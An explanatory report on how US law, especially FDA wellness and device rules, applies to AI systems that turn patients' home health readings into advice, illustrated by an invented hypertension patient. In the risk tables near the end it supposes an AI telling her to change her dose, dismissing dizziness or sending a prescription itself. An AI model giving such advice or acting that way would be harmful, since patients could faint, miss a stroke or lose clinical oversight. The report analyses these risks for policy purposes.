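# Regulation and data governance of AI health advice based on patients' self-monitored data

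## How AI health feedback works and which rules can apply

An AI health feedback system is software that uses an AI model to turn a person's self-monitored data into advice for them. Self-monitored data are health data that patients record outside the clinic, by device or by hand, such as blood pressure, glucose, sleep, steps, symptoms and meals. Officials and researchers often call these "patient-generated health data". The definition in *Conceptualizing a Data Infrastructure for the Capture, Use, and Sharing* (2018), from the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, adds that patients record the data to help address a health concern.

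Systems of this kind do very different jobs. *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management* (Hwang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies published between 2011 and October 2024. Some of the software suggested insulin doses or predicted flare-ups of lung disease, some estimated the carbohydrate in a piece of fruit from a photograph, and some mainly encouraged patients to keep going. Most of it was at an early stage, with 50 of the 66 studies going no further than checking an algorithm or trying the software in a laboratory or usability test. Only ten were randomised controlled trials.

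General-purpose chatbots have since reached far more people than any of those projects. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions of all kinds. The answers are hard to govern because the same advice can be taken as a fitness tip or a medical opinion, depending on who sends it and for what purpose.

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58, lives in the United States and takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure. Each morning she measures her pressure with a home cuff. Her smartwatch logs her steps, heart rate and sleep, and she types her meals into a diary on her phone. At eight o'clock an AI system sends her a message. One morning she reads that her average pressure has risen in a week from 137 over 83 to 146 over 89 (the pressure during heartbeats over the pressure between them, in millimetres of mercury). The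 message also mentions four short nights and three restaurant meals, and suggests a less salty dinner and a walk. Another version might add that her dose looks too low, which could change which rules apply.

### From a cuff reading to a message

Two real systems show how readings from a blood-pressure cuff become a message to the patient. One is a commercial product that OpenAI announced in January 2026 as ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside the chatbot, with its own memory, open at first to a small group from a waiting list. Early users had more than 70 per cent of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so OpenAI ended the separation when it opened the product to US adults on 23 July 2026, under the name Health in ChatGPT. If the user allows it, the chatbot can now draw on connected health data in any conversation, including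 one about where to eat.

The other is Google's Personal Health Agent. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a research framework, not a product, and describes in detail how it works. An orchestrator divides the work among three sub-agents, which handle data science, health expertise and coaching. Each sub-agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools.

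The first step is recording, which Ruth does with the cuff, the watch and her own typing. An app then has to gather the results. On an iPhone, other apps write their readings into a shared store, Apple Health, and ChatGPT reads from there. Android phones have an equivalent, Health Connect. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* listed it as a supported source at the end of November 2026. Some data is lost along the way; for example, a watch maker's own sleep score may never reach the shared store.

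Ruth can also connect the records in her hospital's patient portal, but these have a different weakness. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. If Ruth's doctor changed her tablets last month, the software may use the old ones until she corrects the list.

Next, software has to summarize months of readings in a form a model can use. Heydari and colleagues regarded long series of numbers as a significant challenge for language models, and their design handles the arithmetic separately from the conversation. The data science agent works from three tables: one with a row for each day of activity and sleep, one with a row for each workout, and one showing how values are distributed among other people of the same sex and age group.

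If a user asks whether she is getting fitter, the agent first writes an analysis plan. It chooses measures of fitness (daily steps and resting heart rate, say), picks a period, decides how to handle missing days and selects a statistical test. It then writes code to carry out the plan, runs it in a closed environment and, if the code fails, uses the error message to try again. The plan matters as much as the calculations, because Ruth's blood pressure might appear to be rising when averaged over a week but flat when averaged over three months, and the advice would differ.

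A foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build their products, then interprets the result. OpenAI and Google build on their own models, the GPT series and Gemini. In Google's design, the health expertise agent answers questions such as whether a blood pressure of 137 over 83 is fine, using the user's records, the wearable data and medical sources. The coaching agent helps users set goals and find out what stands in the way through motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

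For each question, the orchestrator chooses a lead agent and calls on the others as needed. A request for advice on sleeping better, based on last week's data, goes to the coach agent, with the data science agent in support. Before replying, the lead agent checks that the draft is coherent, complete and accurate, and that it doesn't ask for information already in the data, such as how long the user slept. Afterwards, the orchestrator stores the user's goals, obstacles and preferences for the next conversation. These steps take time. Heydari and colleagues measured an average of 205 seconds per response, compared with 36 seconds for a simpler system with a single agent.

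The model that interprets a patient's readings can change while the app looks the same. At the July launch, OpenAI named GPT-5.5 Instant as the model for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest health model for paying users. Eleven weeks later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna began to take over ordinary conversations. A patient who used the app through the autumn would have had her readings interpreted by at least two generations of model.

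The advice may come as a reply or unprompted. OpenAI describes "proactive updates", which ChatGPT can send when a new medical record arrives or when it detects a new trend in the connected data. These updates most resemble Ruth's morning message. Since 28 September 2026, users have been able to select a chart or laboratory result and get a personal explanation without typing a question. In July, the chatbot asked permission by default before it used connected data. By the end of November, the default was a general setting, "Allow low-risk actions", which users can change to the stricter "Always ask".

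In the last step, the data are stored and perhaps reused. If Ruth disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data already in a conversation remain until she deletes that conversation. Conversations can also create memories that affect later replies. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company does not train its models on the synced data but may, depending on the user's settings, improve them with conversations that refer to those data. One cuff reading may therefore end up in the cuff maker's app, the phone's shared store, OpenAI's synced copy and the text of a chat, and deleting one copy does not delete the others.

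### Three ways the message can reach her

In the first case, Ruth buys the app herself, accepts the terms, connects her data and reads the messages alone. Health in ChatGPT is built for this case. OpenAI says the product is not for clinical use and directs hospitals and doctors to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians instead.

In a second arrangement, Ruth's clinic supplies the system. The clinic chooses the software and enrols her, and her readings go to its staff as well as to the model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology advises clinics to explain at the start how the care team will use and respond to the data patients send. It also suggests a holding area where the clinic can clean and interpret the data before any of it enters the legal medical record. If Ruth's cuff shows an alarming reading at two in the morning, she may assume that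 someone at the clinic has seen it, when it will stay in the holding area until Monday.

The third arrangement is a trial. Investigators give the AI messages to half of the participants, Ruth among them, and compare the two groups' blood pressure after six months. They then share the dataset with other researchers, who may want it for a quite different purpose.

Heydari and colleagues tested the Personal Health Agent with data from an earlier study of metabolic health, in which 1,165 people had linked their Fitbit accounts, filled in questionnaires and given blood. A review board had approved that study, and the participants had consented to the use of their data in research and publications. The Google team selected 50 of them, worked with doctors to write a background story for each, and had a language model play the patient in conversations with the new system. Nothing suggests that this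 went beyond the consent, but people who volunteered for a metabolism study might not have expected a chatbot to play a patient based on their data.

### Four bodies of rules

Product safety law governs what a maker must show before selling a product that could hurt someone. For health software, the main question is whether the product counts as a medical device. That depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it through design, labelling and claims. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology placed digital blood pressure monitors among the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and activity and sleep trackers among general wellness products, which the FDA did not regulate.

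Ruth's cuff and her watch's sleep tracker thus fall on opposite sides of the line. The AI system uses data from both, but its status depends on the purpose its maker gives it rather than on the status of either device, so the wording of that purpose matters. OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Heydari and colleagues had no product to sell and could be franker, describing their design as "intentionally blurring the lines between consumer wellness and clinical knowledge domains".

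Doctors, nurses and other health professionals owe their patients professional duties, which licensing bodies and courts enforce. Data protection law limits who may collect personal data, how they may use it and with whom they may share it. In the United States, the best-known health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors but not to consumer health apps, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Research ethics rules require an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) to approve research on people before it starts, and usually require participants' informed consent.

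| | Ruth buys the app | Her clinic supplies it | She receives it in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | If the intended use is medical | If the intended use is medical | If the intended use is medical, with special rules for devices under study |
| Professional duty | Only if she involves a clinician | Yes | Yes, for clinicians who treat or monitor her |
| Data protection | Consumer privacy law, rarely HIPAA | HIPAA, for the clinic and its contractors | Depends on who runs the trial; sharing agreements add terms |
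| Research ethics | Only if the company does research on its users | Only if the clinic turns the programme into a study | Yes, before the trial starts |

Only the product safety row stays much the same across the table's columns. A wellness app does not become a medical device just because a clinic hands it out or because Ruth uses it to decide whether to take her tablet. The other three rows depend on who deals with her and why.

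The columns can also overlap. If Ruth buys the app and then shows her doctor a month of messages, the doctor has to decide what to do about them. A company can bring research into its own product, as Google did with a prototype chatbot for Fitbit users. They could ask it health questions after opting in and agreeing in the app to the use of their data for research and development. Heydari and colleagues used questions from that prototype, and from Google Search, Gemini and a Fitbit forum, to work out what a health agent should be able to do.

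The 1,370 questions that Heydari and colleagues collected fell into four types: general health knowledge, the user's own data, wellness advice and personal symptoms. A single conversation can include all four, which makes it even harder to tie one set of rules to one kind of app. Ruth might ask what her average was last week, then what would bring it down, and then mention that she has felt dizzy since Sunday. For questions about personal symptoms, Heydari and colleagues expect real-world agents to offer context and help people reach clinical care, not to replace clinicians.

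People who agree on all of this still disagree about which rules should matter most. Some would treat messages like Ruth's as wellness information, which adults may seek out and use as they see fit so long as the maker does not present it as diagnosis or treatment. Others think that software which interprets a patient's blood pressure and advises her on it functions as a medical device, and that its maker should have to meet the standard of proof required for medical devices. A third group would keep a named clinician responsible for reviewing the data or the advice and acting on what they show. A fourth would attach the rules to the data, so that the same limits apply to any company, clinic or laboratory that holds Ruth's readings.

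## The case for treating the advice as wellness information

On 6 January 2026 Marty Makary, then commissioner of the FDA, explained on television why the agency would reduce its regulation of consumer health software. In the interview, reported in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he said that companies whose products simply provide information could do so without FDA oversight. Makers of wearables had been asking for much the same thing, and OpenAI has since pressed the agency to clarify which AI systems it will not regulate.

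### What supporters argue

Much of their case starts from the fact that people already use AI for health questions. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of policy proposals, cites the company's own survey, in which three in five US adults had recently used AI to understand symptoms, prepare for a visit or make sense of a clinician's instructions. Most health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and users in underserved rural areas send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. Makary thought policing this was futile. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said of ChatGPT and Google, adding that one inaccurate result was no reason to shut a service down. OpenAI's figures show demand, but they don't show whether the answers helped anyone.

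Supporters also expect people to act sooner if they can see their own numbers. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so without her morning message Ruth might not learn of the rise until her next appointment. OpenAI argues that combining medical records with wearable data will help people spot risks earlier and have more productive conversations with clinicians. Its evidence is indirect. In a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for HIV prevention medicine, those who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's models started the medicine at three times the rate of those who did not. People who choose to discuss a medicine with a chatbot may already be more willing to take it, and this chatbot gave standard education and reminders, which is simpler than interpreting a week of readings.

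Premarket review, in which the FDA examines a product before its maker may sell it, suits products that stay the same. Tom Hale, chief executive of the smart-ring maker Oura, wrote in December 2025 that manufacturers must either cut features to stay within the wellness category or accept slower development and a later launch. Makary likewise saw little sense in putting "a rubber stamp" on software that keeps improving. Health in ChatGPT was already changing models by the autumn, quite possibly before a reviewer would have finished examining the old one. The same fact can support the opposite conclusion, since a patient who uses the product in November can learn little about its current model from a test of the July one.

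Light regulation still leaves room to punish false claims afterwards. The FDA can pursue seizures, injunctions and fines, as it reminded the wristband maker WHOOP in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). Private lawsuits are another check. *WHOOP, There It Is* (Karow, 2026), an analysis by a medical device consultant, cites a class action against the company that began in California in November 2025. The weak point is that the FDA may not learn of a problem. It does not enforce its incident-reporting rules for wellness products, so a maker that hears of an injury need not tell the agency.

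Few supporters want no regulation at all. Makary set the limit at treatment, saying "We don't want people changing their medicines" because of a rough estimate. OpenAI accepts FDA review for higher-risk systems intended for diagnosis or treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports a graded approach to risk but wants the word "device" used only for products that meet the legal definition.

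The wearable makers also differ among themselves. Oura wants a third category, "digital health screeners", for features that look for signs of high blood pressure or sleep apnoea. These features would have to meet accuracy standards without going through the full process for a diagnostic tool. A WHOOP executive urged caution about the idea, according to AppleInsider's *Oura's FDA lobbying benefits Apple Watch if everyone's smart about the risks*.

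### The two tests for a wellness product

Makary was promoting the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency had published the same day. The FDA issued it without public input, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*. It is non-binding guidance that describes how the agency intends to use its powers.

The case rests partly on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded from the definition of a medical device any software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA also does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products that do meet the definition, a practice known as enforcement discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) distinguishes between the two. A low-risk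 sleep app that mentions no disease falls outside device law. An app that links healthy habits to a chronic disease depends on the FDA's discretion, which the agency could withdraw without Congress's approval.

A product counts as a general wellness product only if its maker intends it solely for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and other people.

The wellness test covers claims about matters such as weight, fitness, sleep and stress that mention no disease. It also covers claims that tie a healthy habit to a chronic disease, if medical opinion generally accepts the link and the maker says the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. In one of the FDA's examples, a calorie tracker can advertise that a balanced diet may help people live well with high blood pressure.

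The risk test is mostly about physical safety. A product fails if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses technology, such as a laser, that could injure people unless it is subject to specific controls. A glucose sensor with tiny needles therefore fails, even if its maker sells it only to people without diabetes who are curious about how food affects their glucose. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether the agency actively regulates other products of the same type.

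The main addition in 2026 covers sensors that estimate what is happening in the body without breaking the skin. Wellness products that use these sensors may show values, ranges, trends, baselines and summaries over time, and may relate this information to sleep, activity or stress. If a value looks like one that clinicians use, the maker must have validated it, for instance through its own testing. The FDA gives the example of a wristband that reports hours slept, pulse and blood pressure.

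A product falls outside the wellness category when its maker intends the numbers for screening, diagnosis, monitoring, alerting or managing a disease. The FDA looks at the advertising, what the screen shows and what the product does, as well as the label. A product can fall outside the category if it names a disease or a diagnostic threshold, recommends a specific clinical action, guides treatment or claims clinical accuracy. A wellness product may suggest that a visit to a health professional could be helpful, as long as it does not name a condition, call the reading abnormal or keep sending alerts to manage a disease.

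These limits are much tighter than Makary suggested on television, where he said the "only stipulation" was that makers should not claim medical-grade accuracy. The Congressional Research Service noted that the guidance does not specifically address AI products and that developers cannot always tell whether the policy covers their products.

### The WHOOP dispute

The FDA rewrote its policy after a public dispute over a WHOOP wristband. In May 2025, WHOOP added a Blood Pressure Insights feature to the band, which the agency had until then treated as a wellness product, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025). After the user calibrates the feature once with an ordinary cuff, it estimates her blood pressure each morning from her heart rate, the variation between heartbeats and the pattern of blood flow while she slept.

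FDA staff met the company twice that month, and WHOOP set out its legal position in a letter of 2 June. The politics seemed to favour the company. At the end of June, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

The FDA still sent the warning letter on 14 July. It argued mainly that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker writes beside it. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices although their labels never mentioned diagnosis. It pointed to the feature's dial, which used green, yellow and orange to mark a target range, and to a web page that promised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA wrote that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh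 the design, and that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Even with a wellness purpose, the feature would have failed the risk test, because a wrong reading could delay treatment.

WHOOP replied that the feature showed people how their bodies respond to training, stress and poor sleep, and did not diagnose anything. The company had trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. WHOOP stressed that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy, which was fair, but the FDA had not vouched for it either. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, WHOOP added that the Cures Act protected the feature and that it told members, through disclaimers in the app, not to use it for medical decisions.

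In August WHOOP refused to submit the feature for review or stop selling it. In September the FDA issued a general safety warning about unauthorised blood pressure devices, including watches and rings. Wrong readings could lead to missed diagnoses, stroke and early death, according to the summary in epocrates' *FDA warns against unauthorized blood pressure devices* (2025). Less than four months later, in its January guidance, the FDA accepted wrist-worn blood pressure estimates as a possible wellness function.

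The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), cited the changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, and the agency's own updated guidance. The FDA would not enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", but the decision did not cover other products or later changes. Makary had resigned in May, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) noted in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, so the policy had continued after he left.

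WHOOP sold the feature throughout the dispute. For supporters of light regulation, this meant that customers didn't lose a useful product over a legal theory that the FDA later dropped. The case is less encouraging about punishment after the fact, because eleven months after calling the product illegal and dangerous, the FDA had neither stopped its sale nor shown it to be safe.

### Ruth's message under the two tests

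Suppose Ruth's neighbour, who is also 58 but has no diagnosis, uses the same app and gets the same morning message about a rising average and short nights. For the neighbour, this looks much like the FDA's wristband example, because the message shows a trend alongside sleep data and then gives ordinary advice. For Ruth, who has a diagnosis and a prescription, the same message indicates whether her disease is under control.

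The FDA has not ruled on any of the sentences below, so the entries are readings of its guidance.

| What the app writes | To the neighbour | To Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| "Your average rose this week, after four short nights" | Probably wellness, if the values are validated | Doubtful, since it may amount to monitoring her disease |
| "Walking may help living well with high blood pressure" | Accepted wording, but it does not fit her | Accepted wording, but risky beside her own readings |
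| "A check with a health professional may be helpful" | Wellness, as an occasional notice | Wellness once, but disease management if it comes every morning |
| "You are above the threshold for high blood pressure" | Outside the category | Outside the category |
| "Your dose looks too low" | Does not arise | Outside the category |

The second row involves two parts of the guidance that are hard to reconcile. The FDA lets a maker claim that healthy habits may help people live well with high blood pressure, but a few paragraphs later it excludes products that refer to specific diseases. The exclusion appears in the passage on sensor readings, so the agency may have meant it only for products that show such readings. An app that puts the permitted claim directly under Ruth's weekly average would test that interpretation.

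A larger difficulty is that both women have the same product, and Ruth's private use of it does not change the purpose its maker intended. The answer is less clear if the app imports her medicine list and uses it to adjust its advice.

### Whether makers can choose the category by choosing the words

Critics of the wellness approach object that a company can escape device rules by rewriting a label. WHOOP's description of its changes partly supports this objection. In Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, a spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" and said they left the feature's benefits intact. MedTech Dive reported that one change moved the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think it was classifying blood pressure clinically. Presumably, such changes also left the harm from a wrong estimate much the same.

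Defenders answer that intended use depends on more than disclaimers. Under the federal rule that the FDA cited against WHOOP, the agency may infer a maker's intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Karow thought the "inherently associated" argument was a stretch because it would make bathroom scales into medical devices, but she still found that WHOOP relied too much on disclaimers. She pointed out that the company sold the blood pressure feature in its top subscription tier, alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical devices.

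The appearance of a reading can also affect safety. A green zone on a dial may reassure a user when a bare number would not, so removing a clinical-looking scale could change what she does next. WHOOP's changes may have affected users' behavior in this way, although neither the company nor the FDA has published evidence that users now read the dial differently.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, written by two students and published by the Petrie-Flom Center, applies the broad reading of intended use to OpenAI. It argues that OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle the matter, because the company knows people will ask about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish, and a chatbot without safeguards against such use invites it by design. That argument would also cover many other products, since people use search engines for the same purpose. Karow similarly objects that, in the WHOOP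 letter, the FDA relied on reports of people monitoring their hypertension without saying how many there were.

The argument is stronger against a system that has the patient's records. A bathroom scale gives everyone the same kind of number, but an AI system connected to Ruth's hospital portal receives her diagnosis and prescription and can tailor its advice to them. Its maker would therefore struggle to call the management of her disease an accidental use. Chatbots add another complication, because nobody at the company writes or approves each sentence. Even if a maker kept every label and advertisement within the guidance, its model could still generate a statement that Ruth has crossed a diagnostic threshold.

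So makers cannot choose a product's regulatory category by disclaimer alone, but they have considerable room to do so by combining wording and design. Mondaq's *FDA warning letter reminds industry that wellness claims only go so far*, a legal commentary, raised the possibility that companies would also invoke the First Amendment to defend truthful wellness claims about products that the FDA regards as devices.

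### How much harm a wrong message does

This freedom is a concern to the extent that wrong advice causes harm. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but treats the technology as safe when the manufacturer makes no claims about disease. Karow doubts that giving someone with hypertension a rough idea of her blood pressure does much harm, since she will probably seek a proper test if she sees a warning sign.

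A falsely low reading gives her no warning. In its 2025 letter, the FDA described how a patient could see normal numbers at home and high ones at the surgery, have the difference put down to nerves by her doctor, and go without treatment while the damage to her heart, brain and kidneys builds up. The agency did not estimate how often this happens. When it relaxed the policy in January 2026, it again gave no estimate, and it warned that classifying a product as wellness does not show that the product is safe or effective.

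The case for light regulation therefore depends on the factual claim that errors in this kind of advice seldom cause serious harm. A low number of injury reports would not prove this, because makers of wellness products do not have to file them. For patients like Ruth, the claim holds only if false reassurance is rare or people who receive it still take their tablets and see their doctors.

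## The case for regulating the advice as a medical device

The maker of a wellness product does not have to show that false reassurance is rare among patients like Ruth. Supporters of device regulation would make the company prove this before millions of people start following its messages.

### Why supporters want the evidence first

Advice about treatment can injure people directly. If the app tells Ruth that her dose looks too low and she takes a second tablet, her blood pressure may fall far enough for her to faint. Insulin leaves less room for error, because too large a dose can make someone lose consciousness within hours. Advice to do nothing can be just as dangerous if it keeps a person with chest pain at home.

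These mistakes are also hard for patients to catch. A doctor who reads that Ruth's dose looks too low can check the suggestion against her kidney function and her other medicines, while Ruth has little to judge it by except how confident the message sounds. The FDA is considering whether, for this reason, software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). With some functions, such as a wristband's blood pressure estimate, even a doctor could not tell from the output that it was wrong.

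A fault in a widely used model can also harm far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can reach every user at once. Regulators who wait for evidence of injuries may wait a long time, since nobody is likely to trace a stroke in 2031 to reassuring messages the AI sent in 2026.

The FDA heard versions of this case in autumn 2026, after it asked the public how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and device companies all commented. Provider groups urged the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped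 to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have a stake in the answer, since doctors may be blamed if developers are not. The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for risk-based oversight.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, would go further. He told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. That would be hard to do under current device law, which applies only to products with a medical purpose. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, described commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

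A few companies want the FDA involved too. Sharif Vakili runs UpDoc, whose AI follows up with patients between visits. He argued that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors followed by a backlash.

### What device status would add

According to a summary by the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank, US law treats AI as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I products need no review before sale. The maker of a Class II product usually files a 510(k) to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. Class III products need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

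After release, the maker of a medical device must run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Applying this reporting duty to AI health advice would close the gap that the wellness policy leaves.

Regulating a product as a device does not always require the evidence a patient might expect, though. Many 510(k) filings include no clinical trial. The maker of Ruth's cuff had to show that it measures pressure accurately, not that people who own one have fewer strokes. An AI system might similarly pass by giving advice that matches medical guidelines, without evidence that patients who receive it do any better.

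Almost no generative AI device has gone through any of these routes. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports one, an UpDoc product that the agency cleared on 23 December 2025. It describes a language model that handles the conversation on top of a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. The two counts may differ only in whether they include such a hybrid as generative AI. A product built this way could talk freely with Ruth about her week, but it could suggest a new dose only by following rules that people had written and checked beforehand.

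Other companies have added AI advice without premarket review. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and makes personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission. The sensor is a regulated device, so the FDA oversees the measurement much more closely than the advice based on it.

### Why the exclusion for doctors' software does not cover Ruth

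Much of the AI that doctors use escapes device rules through a different part of the 21st Century Cures Act, the law that also excluded healthy-lifestyle software. This exclusion covers clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide on care. It has four conditions, and the software must meet them all:

- It does not analyse medical images or certain kinds of medical signal.
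- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A message to Ruth fails the third condition because she is not a health professional. Her app would still fail if it cited guidelines and explained its reasoning, because the fourth condition also concerns a professional's review. Congress exempted software that meets these conditions because a trained person could reject a recommendation before it reached the patient.

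If the system sends "consider a higher dose" to Ruth's doctor, together with the readings and the relevant guideline, the software may fall outside device law, provided it meets the other conditions. This exemption does not apply if the system sends the same words to Ruth's phone. Supporters of device regulation would likewise regulate advice to patients more strictly than advice to doctors.

Software that does not qualify for the exclusion is a device only if it has a medical purpose and the healthy-lifestyle exclusion does not apply. In a 2019 draft guidance, the FDA proposed not to enforce device requirements for patient software that addressed non-serious conditions and whose reasoning patients could review themselves, but it dropped the proposal from the final guidance in 2022.

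### The FDA's two axes of risk

The 500 comments responded to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, another law firm, points out that the paper also leaves open which functions are devices. The FDA's ideas about risk therefore apply to Ruth's app only if it is first found to be a device, which is the question that matters most to its maker.

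The agency proposes to place each function on a grid. One axis describes what the software does, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four steps: giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The other axis describes how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the grid to the usual method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A wrong output is more likely to hurt someone when there is less oversight.

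Innolitics relays the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high risk even though the software only gives advice. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

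The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a message can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. At least once a product counts as a device, its maker would therefore have less room to lower its risk by rewording its messages than under the wellness policy.

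The FDA has not placed any messages like Ruth's, so the positions below are a reading of its approach.

| Message to Ruth | What the software does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Your average rose this week" | Informs | Usually limited, but a mistaken "your average is steady" could hide a dangerous rise |
| "Try a less salty dinner and a walk" | Directs, mildly | Limited for most people |
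| "Your dizziness can wait until your next appointment" | Directs | Severe, if the cause is a stroke or a reaction to her tablet |
| "Change your dose: take two tablets from tonight" | Directs, strongly | Severe, since she could faint and fall |

In all four cases, Ruth still decides what to do. If the system itself sent the new prescription to her pharmacy, it would move along the first axis from directing an action to taking one.

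The opposite of the third message can also cause harm. An app could avoid missing strokes by sending every dizzy user to hospital, but users would then pay for needless care, worry more and eventually ignore its advice. The FDA is considering both kinds of error, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed in its comment that a risk assessment should count both.

A conversation can also move from one cell of the grid to another. Ruth might begin by asking for her average, then mention the dizziness and end by asking whether to skip tomorrow's tablet. On Innolitics' reading, the FDA would assess where a conversation could realistically go, so a maker could not rely on the first answer being harmless.

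The Chamber disputes the idea that software is riskier because a patient uses it. It argues that the risk depends on whether there are safeguards between the output and a clinical decision. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The contrast is a good one, but it also gives the FDA's side some support. The second tool is dangerous largely because the patient can act on its recommendation with nobody checking, as Ruth can when she buys her app herself.

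The Chamber's practical complaint, that two companies could now put the same product in different parts of the grid, is harder to answer. The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples, but it also fears that manufacturers would design around sharp boundaries instead of reducing risk. Covington found no explanation of how the grid relates to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

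### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

A system that accepts any question and can answer it in many ways has too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The FDA would borrow its approach from medical training. Examiners sample a new doctor's knowledge and judgement instead of testing her on every case she will meet. They also watch her practise under supervision and reassess her later. The agency would test the finished product that patients use, not the foundation model on its own.

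The first stage, benchmarking, takes place without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might test, which cover safety, clinical skill, consistency and, for systems that carry out tasks, the ability to act safely. For Ruth's app, the testers could check whether it:

- notices when a conversation has become urgent, and resists reassuring her too much;
- questions an implausible cuff reading instead of giving advice based on it;
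- knows which other medicines interact with her tablet;
- gives the same advice when she rewords the question, and works as well for people with other accents or levels of literacy.

The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches of increasing rigour. The maker could run the system on past patients' data, or run it in a working clinic without showing its messages to anyone involved in care. It could also have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge how the system handles real cases. The most rigorous approach is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

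The first four approaches can show whether the messages are sound, but only a prospective study can show what patients do at home after reading them and whether their blood pressure falls.

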